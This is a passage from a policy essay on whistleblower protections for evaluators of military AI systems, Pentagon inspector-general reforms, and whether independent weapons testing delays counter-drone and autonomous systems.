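A breach of procedure is often easier to report. If soldiers had used the gun before anyone signed for its risk, the tester could point to a specific rule and a missing signature. The law can therefore protect someone who reports missing paperwork more firmly than someone who reports a disputed danger to life.

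The word "public" is also ambiguous. The people most at risk from a weapon may be its crew, as with Ajax, and a lawyer could dispute whether they count as the public. The Department of Energy's rule for its contractors, in the eCFR's *Protected conduct*, avoids this problem by covering dangers "to employees or to public health or safety". Copying that wording into the defence contractors' law and adding "service members" would be a simple fix.

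A soldier who writes to Congress or an inspector general doesn't have to meet the danger test, because any lawful communication to them is protected. If a sergeant and a civilian engineer on the same test team sent the same letter to the same senator, the sergeant would have stronger protection.

### What inspectors general have to investigate

Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to independently audit federal agencies and investigate waste, fraud and abuse. The Pentagon has one with powers set by law. The armed services have their own, who are much closer to the people they investigate. An Army inspector general serves on a commander's personal staff and investigates when the commander directs it, according to STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026).

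Glenn Fine, then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, told Congress that the services must report to his office any allegation of misconduct against generals, admirals, senior civilian executives or presidential appointees (Fine (2018)). The office evaluates each allegation. If one deserves investigation, the office either investigates it or supervises an investigation by a service's inspector general and reviews the final report.

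The Pentagon's inspector general also handles contractors' complaints of reprisal. When service members complain of reprisal, it either shares the work with the services' own offices or supervises them. Civilian employees normally take reprisal complaints to the Special Counsel. None of these duties requires an inspector general to test a weapon. The Pentagon's inspector general would have to evaluate an allegation that a general hid a tester's results, because that would be misconduct, but might have nothing to investigate if the general read the results and signed off anyway.

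An inspector general can choose to audit a programme, but auditors tend to check whether officials followed the rules. In November 2026 the Pentagon inspector general's office announced a large audit of defence contracts, loans and shareholdings, including deals for AI and drones. It will examine whether officials obeyed the law and resisted "improper influence", according to LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Bloomberg story. The audit could find that a company got a contract unfairly, but it probably won't measure how often that company's classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone.

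Congress may become more receptive to evaluators' concerns. LB.ua reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will control them from January, which will give them the committee chairs and the power to demand documents. Some have promised to investigate conflicts of interest in Pentagon buying. A tester would still have to persuade them to give an error rate as much attention as the investments of the President's son.

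### If the evidence is classified

Whistleblower laws don't permit anyone to publish secrets. A tester who gave a newspaper a gun's classified error rates could be prosecuted, even if the rates showed that the gun was dangerous.

Lawful disclosure means giving the information to someone with the right clearance and a reason to know, through a system approved for it. The tester might call the inspector general's office, say only that the complaint is classified, and ask for a secure way to send it. An unclassified summary can help if someone with authority has checked it, but a tester who decides alone that a summary is safe takes a personal risk.

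The Special Counsel and inspectors general can receive classified disclosures from civilian employees. The law covering these employees protects a classified disclosure to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. The counter-drone gun's test scores might meet both conditions, but many AI systems are tested on data that might not, such as footage from a spy drone or transcripts of intercepted radio calls.

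Staff and contractors of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies have another route to Congress, which starts with an inspector general. It is for reporting an "urgent concern", a term that excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the concern is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An evaluator who thought an imagery model was failing would have to report this as a serious problem in an intelligence activity, not as a disagreement about how much error is tolerable.

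Secrecy also makes it harder for an evaluator to get advice. A lawyer who could explain all this may lack a clearance, and a colleague who could check the calculation may lack access to the programme, as happened on the A-12.

### The Pentagon's new rules on complaints

President Trump has dismissed at least 17 inspectors general since January 2025, according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, was among them. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law requiring the President to give Congress notice and reasons, but didn't reinstate anyone. Trump also removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in early 2025. The offices of those dismissed kept working, but their new heads know that the President may remove them too.

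On 30 September 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's inspectors general to assess a complaint's credibility within seven duty days and then close it or open an investigation. He told them to use "artificial intelligence with human oversight" to speed this up, according to Defense News' *What troops need to know about Hegseth’s new memos for the force*. They must also track people who submit several complaints without credible evidence. MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul sparks oversight alarm* adds that they must dismiss complaints filed more than a year after the event unless there is new evidence.

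Hegseth argued that complainers and poor performers had "weaponized" the system. According to Air University's official account of his speech, *Hegseth says promotions retention to be based on meritocracy not quotas*, he said commanders avoided necessary risks because they feared a blemish on their records. In their Reuters story, Ali and Stewart found current and former officials who agreed that people can use complaints to settle scores. A baseless complaint that stays open for a year can also ruin an innocent officer's career and take investigators' time away from serious complaints.

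*Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that campaigners and members of both parties in Congress objected to the changes, fearing they would discourage whistleblowers. In a letter to Hegseth, House Oversight Democrats (2025) argued that the seven-day deadline conflicts with a rule giving the services' inspectors general five working days to report allegations against senior officials, but an office could probably meet both deadlines. Their stronger point was that nothing stops an office from treating a complaint as not credible simply because time ran out.

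The Democrats also objected to fortnightly updates that tell the subject of a complaint what investigators will do next, because a guilty person could destroy evidence or pressure witnesses. The Army partly addressed this in a March 2026 directive. STL.News reports that the Army's updates can't name witnesses or describe evidence, and that a lawyer checks them first. They can still include "forthcoming steps", which might warn a programme manager that someone was about to ask for the test logs.

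The Army's definition of credible evidence isn't too strict for testers. The information must come from an identifiable source or be corroborated, and it must raise a factual question that would make a reasonable authority look further. A signed calculation with the trial data attached should qualify. The rule on repeat complaints is more worrying, because an office can close a repeated complaint that contains no new facts even if the hazard remains. Evaluators may need to repeat a warning for years, as the Ajax scientists did about vibration. To supply new facts, a tester could attach results from each new version of a model, but only with access to it.

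The handling of a credible complaint may matter most. Once an Army inspector general refers it to a commander, the commander decides what to do and can usually judge its credibility separately. This is less of a change than it sounds, because Army inspectors general never had command authority. But a commander who has asked for a gun would be judging a complaint about the people supplying it. Complaints made through the Pentagon inspector general's hotline are exempt from the Army's seven-day credibility check, and in certain cases from the commander's credibility check too, so a soldier may do better to start there.

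On 6 October 2026 Hegseth announced limits on anonymous complaints. Inspectors general will consider one only if it concerns fraud, waste or abuse, or if it gives detailed and believable evidence of serious misconduct, lawbreaking or a major threat to public health or safety, according to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026). He said the policy would protect people who report real misconduct. A tester may still be able to report a danger anonymously, but specific evidence about a weapon can reveal who sent it, for example if only four people saw the wet-road results.

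### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people inside AI companies who report dangers. The bill went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues published their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), for a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) didn't list it among enacted laws on 3 August.

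The bill would let current and former employees and independent contractors report violations of federal law, or certain dangers to public safety, public health or national security, to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. Someone punished for reporting could get their job back with double back pay and interest, and a non-disclosure agreement couldn't be used to silence them.

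Gitau and colleagues mention no exclusion for military work, so the bill would probably protect an engineer at a company that sells AI to the Pentagon. That engineer may already be protected under the defence contractors' law. The bill would add danger to national security as a separate ground for protection, which could cover a report about a model that fails in combat without endangering the public. The bill wouldn't protect a tester employed by the government.

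If a company lets an outside research group test a model before release without paying it, the bill might not protect the group's researchers against the company, because they don't work for it. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone with access to a system under a written agreement. They cite the history of a law on shareholder fraud, under which the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary.

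Gitau and colleagues also object to the bill's wording on how companies respond. It protects someone who reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so the employee may have to show both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate. They fear that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. A court might well decide that a cosmetic response wasn't appropriate, but several people would have to risk their jobs before anyone knew. The wording does give companies a reason to answer their evaluators, but it would be better to require an answer directly and protect the evaluator whether or not the answer was a good one.

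### How Britain differs

British law on public interest disclosure, introduced in 1998, protects most workers, including civil servants and contractors' employees. A worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger, and that disclosing this is in the public interest, can report it to the employer or, under stricter conditions, to certain outsiders. The law covers danger to "any individual", so a British tester need not show that a vehicle's crew are members of the public. An employment tribunal can award compensation to a worker who is punished or dismissed for making such a report.

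The law doesn't cover members of the armed forces. On Ajax, the Dstl scientists could have used it, but the lieutenant colonel who ran the trials couldn't. Service personnel can use the Ministry of Defence's internal reporting routes, and can make a formal service complaint if someone treats them badly for doing so. An independent ombudsman can review how the service handled that complaint.

A disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act loses whistleblower protection, so British evaluators of classified systems also have to find an authorised recipient. A tribunal would decide whether the ministry had punished a scientist for warning about the Ajax armoured vehicle, and could award a large sum if it had, but it wouldn't decide whether the vehicle was safe to ride in.

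## Does independent review delay weapons that forces need?

Independent review can delay weapons, and soldiers can die while they wait. But GAO found in 2015 that serious disputes with the Pentagon's testing office were uncommon and that few caused long delays or added much expense. The Pentagon has since written rules to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Those rules give people who request such a weapon much of what evaluators lack, including a written reason for any refusal.

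### The argument for speed

Hegseth set out the argument at the National War College on 7 November 2025. He wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, meaning he would accept a greater chance that a new weapon falls short so that troops get it sooner. He thought an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today was far better than a perfect weapon that never leaves testing. He did call early and frequent testing essential at certain stages, and objected only to "testing for the sake of testing".

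Drones are the best example for his side. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, tested long-range attack drones under jamming in Alaska in June 2025. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, told reporters there that "we are just really far behind", according to Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025). In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new technology can make a drone obsolete before the army has finished buying it. If an evaluator takes six months to review such a drone, it may be obsolete before the review ends.

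Reviewers are also more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous weapon than for delaying a useful one. An inquiry will name the reviewer who approved a gun that shoots down a friendly helicopter, but if a reviewer holds the gun back for a year, nobody will trace the deaths of soldiers killed by drones in that year to the decision. Reviewers therefore have a reason to ask for more trials than the danger justifies, just as the programme office's delivery date gives it a reason to ask for fewer.

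Duplicate reviews also cause delay, since each one takes a month. If the Army has reviewed a gun and the Air Force wants to use it in the same way, a second review of the same evidence adds little, as in the earlier example of five reviewers who all read one summary.

These are good arguments, but Hegseth's most striking figure doesn't support them. He said the Pentagon's old requirements process often took over 300 days to approve one document. The Pentagon spent that time deciding what to buy, so the figure doesn't show how long safety reviews take.

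He also said that technical rigour comes only from the people most engaged in a programme, and promised to end long reviews by people "out of the loop". The Nimrod and Ajax teams were engaged and still misjudged the danger. Outside reviewers are sometimes out of the loop because the programme office keeps them there, as the A-12 office did with the Pentagon's cost analyst. They would be faster and more useful if they got the data sooner.

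### Testing as a "blocker"

The Pentagon's AI strategy applies the same thinking. This memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

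The strategy directs the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the laws on DOT&E or live-fire testing. But the standard for grading hazards, the instruction on who signs off on them and the manual on operational testing of AI are Pentagon policy, and the strategy doesn't exempt safety rules from the board's power. The under secretary also oversees developmental testing, so the same official is responsible for testing and for the board that can waive testing requirements.

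The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without an error, so testers would have to run 1,000 a day to finish in time. A team could do that by replaying recorded drone footage, but not if it had to fly an aircraft for each trial.

According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", so "imperfect alignment" could mean AI that does something its users didn't intend or merely offices that haven't agreed with one another. On the first reading, the claim is probably right for a program that drafts routine emails but much harder to defend for one that picks targets, and the strategy doesn't distinguish between the two.

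A small Pentagon rule on data requests is a more useful model for evaluators. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The under secretary then fixes the problem or takes it to the Deputy Secretary. No such rule helps a tester who asks a programme office for 40 more trials and is refused.

### A duty to answer people who want a weapon

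The memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a 10-day target for legal reviews and requires refusals to be signed, as described earlier. It also requires every barrier to approval to have a named owner, a deadline and an escalation route, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials must record any delay or refusal that they can't settle quickly and send it to more senior officials.

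Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, receives the refusals. It will also hold technical data and common hazard assessments for weapon safety reviews, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. An Air Force tester could save months by reading the Army's findings on the same gun. The Russian-language newspaper Kommersant reports Hegseth's complaint that approvals get stuck in slow, disconnected, sequential steps. Running the steps at the same time would cut the delay without removing any of them.

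Approvers must also reuse earlier approvals and test data when commanders face the same threat. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Suppose a tester discovers, six months after the review, that the gun's classifier confuses one type of friendly helicopter with a drone. The services could not repeat the review, because the gun has not changed and the risk is not new. Extending the exception to cover new evidence would allow them to.

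Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Under it, officials record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections Vincent describes concern lawyers. The armed services now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, where the first version had named a deputy general counsel.

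### Weighing delay against danger

Commanders should count the risk of delay, and the September memo has them weigh it alongside the risk of using the weapon. Either risk can be greater. Suppose drones kill one soldier a month at a base abroad and the counter-drone gun would prevent those deaths. Three more soldiers would die during another three months of trials. The earlier trials couldn't rule out a 26% chance that a gun would shoot down a friendly helicopter over its lifetime. If a helicopter carries 10 people, the expected toll is at most 2.6 deaths. Even if more trials were certain to expose the fault, more people would die during the delay than the trials could be expected to save, so the commander should take the gun now.

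At a base in the United States where drones have only taken photographs, the same three-month delay may cause no deaths, while the 2.6 deaths are still at stake. The September memo is mainly about such bases. Its title refers to protecting "American Airspace Sovereignty", and Vincent reports that recent incursions have raised fears of foreign surveillance. An attack could still come at any time, so waiting carries some risk, but the case for speed is weaker at these bases than on a front line.

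Often the commander doesn't have to choose between using the weapon now and finishing the trials. The memo tells approvers to grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate "low or manageable" risk. A base could use the gun at once and lock it whenever a friendly helicopter is due, while the trials continue. But "manageable" isn't one of the four risk levels in MIL-STD-882, and a programme office could apply it to almost any risk.

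The memo keeps some safeguards. According to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, it doesn't change the existing rules on using counter-drone systems, and it doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members. Delivering a system counts as success only if its operators can use it lawfully and safely. A tester could quote these passages in a letter, but they don't make anyone responsible for deciding whether an approval has compromised safety.

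### What if an evaluator could use the same rules?

The September memo shows that the Pentagon can impose a duty to answer quickly. The table compares the memo's main rules with a hypothetical version for evaluators.

| For someone who wants a counter-drone weapon | For an evaluator who reports a serious hazard |
|---|---|
| Anyone who refuses the request signs an explanation and sends it to the task force | Anyone who rejects the report signs an explanation and sends it to an office outside the programme |
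| Every barrier has an owner, a deadline and an escalation route | Every open hazard dispute has the same |
| After 30 days of silence, the requester notifies the Secretary's front office | After 30 days of silence, the evaluator does |
| Officials record delay as a "risk of inaction" | Officials record the disputed hazard beside it |
| Approvers must use earlier approvals and test results | Approvers must also read earlier failures and objections |

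Under the existing rules, an official has to explain refusing the gun but not approving it, so approving it is less work when the evidence is balanced. With the second column, both decisions would take the same amount of work.

Independent review needn't slow programmes much, because a deadline also binds the evaluator. A dispute that must end by a set date does less damage than one that lasts through a year of meetings. Software that developers retrain every month would need a limit shorter than 30 days.

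The task force would be a poor judge of these disputes. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". That attitude is sensible for people whose job is to get guns to bases, but objections should go to a body with less stake in the outcome, such as DOT&E or a weapon safety board. The task force could still give that body its estimate of the harm a delay would cause.

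### How much delay does testing cause?

Complaints that testers hold up weapons are much older than Hegseth's reforms. In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief appointed an independent team to examine whether testers were adding undue requirements, cost and delay, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). The team found no significant evidence that testers typically did so.

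A few years later, Congress asked for another review, which GAO published as *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). DOT&E had overseen 454 programmes between the 2010 and 2014 financial years. GAO asked the armed services which of them had been in a significant dispute with the office, and they named 42, or about 9%. GAO then studied 10 programmes with the most significant disputes. It found that DOT&E had raised valid and substantive concerns in all 10, and that many of the disputes had ended, or were likely to end, in the office's favour at limited cost.

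Three of the 10 disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule. Settling the ones over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. The third was about whether to put off survivability tests on the aircraft carrier CVN 78 for several years so that the ship could deploy on time. If the 32 disputes that GAO didn't study had considerable effects at the same rate, about 13 programmes would have been affected, or 3% of the total. The true share was probably lower because GAO chose its 10 from the worst disputes.

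The services had good reason to name as many disputes as they could, so the low count is more convincing. They also had grounds for complaint. Some officials told GAO that DOT&E wanted more testing than necessary and ignored how little money programmes had for it.

GAO's study doesn't settle the argument about drones. It counted only disputes, so it leaves out the time spent on undisputed testing. It's also more than a decade old, and a two-month wait that would matter little for an aircraft carrier could use up much of a small drone's useful life. The study also doesn't cover the radio licences and network approvals that the counter-drone memo is meant to speed up. Those may well be as slow as Hegseth says, but speeding them up doesn't justify less safety testing.

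GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing suggests a different way to save time. Its 13 recommendations include involving testers when a programme plans its acquisition strategy, testing in repeated short rounds, and asking users for their views throughout. GAO also wants more use of "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Early involvement would also help evaluators, because their objections are easiest to accept at the planning stage.

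### The cost of a late repair

Skipping a test saves time only if the weapon works. The British Army got its first usable force of Ajax vehicles more than five years late. Noise and vibration were one cause of the delay and stopped the trials more than once. Reviewing the scientists' warnings would not have taken five years. The US Army was due to have bought most of its Bradleys before the live-fire tests ended, so many of the improvements had to be made to vehicles already built.

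A rough calculation shows when more testing pays for itself. Suppose the counter-drone gun's classifier fails because the camera is too coarse, and a better camera would add $20,000 to the cost of each gun if fitted in the factory but $120,000 if fitted in the field. For 500 guns, finding the fault late would cost an extra $50 million. Trials costing $2 million would therefore save money on average if they had more than a 4% chance of exposing such a fault in time, without counting any lives saved.

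The argument is weaker when the fault is purely in software, because developers can send a fix to every gun overnight. But they have to find the fault first, and every gun runs the same faulty model until they do.

### Who will test the Autonomous Warfare Command's systems?

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the forces that use drones, the money to buy them and much of the testing close together. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and wants it to have "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. These are some of the powers of an armed service, including its own budget and the authority to buy weapons. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the command, and report directly to Hegseth.

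National Law Review expects the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems to handle developmental testing and a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing. The task force would also train the troops and deploy the systems. As under the Senate's draft law, the testers would work for the people who had promised to deliver the weapons. Cheap drones bought in small batches may never cost enough to count as major programmes, so DOT&E, with its much smaller staff, would have to single them out for oversight.

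West and Strasiser do want evidence. In a letter of 19 October they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised not to declare a system ready "on paper". This is a better standard than relying on a contractor's marketing, and competitions are a good way to find out which drone flies furthest or survives jamming.

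Exercises and combat are poor ways to find a rare danger. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 200 flights would have a 37% chance of completing a 200-flight exercise without a mistake (0.995^200), and it might well win the exercise. Combat has a further weakness as a test, because troops can see that a drone hit something but may never learn that it was the wrong target.

The Army wants to speed up its autonomous weapons and combat vehicles so that units have them by the 2028 financial year, which is a tight schedule. West and Strasiser's memo of 30 November sets dates for guidance to the forces, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, whose name is due to reach the President by 7 January 2027. Vincent reports no date for testing, and MeriTalk notes that the October letter gives no date for operational testing either.

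Much of the detail is still unsettled, so this is an easy time to give the command's testers a route for dissent. West and Strasiser have promised not to "replace one bureaucracy with another", and this route wouldn't require a new one. The Secretary's front office already takes notices from people who have waited 30 days for permission to use a counter-drone weapon, and it could also take them from testers whose concerns have gone unanswered for 30 days.
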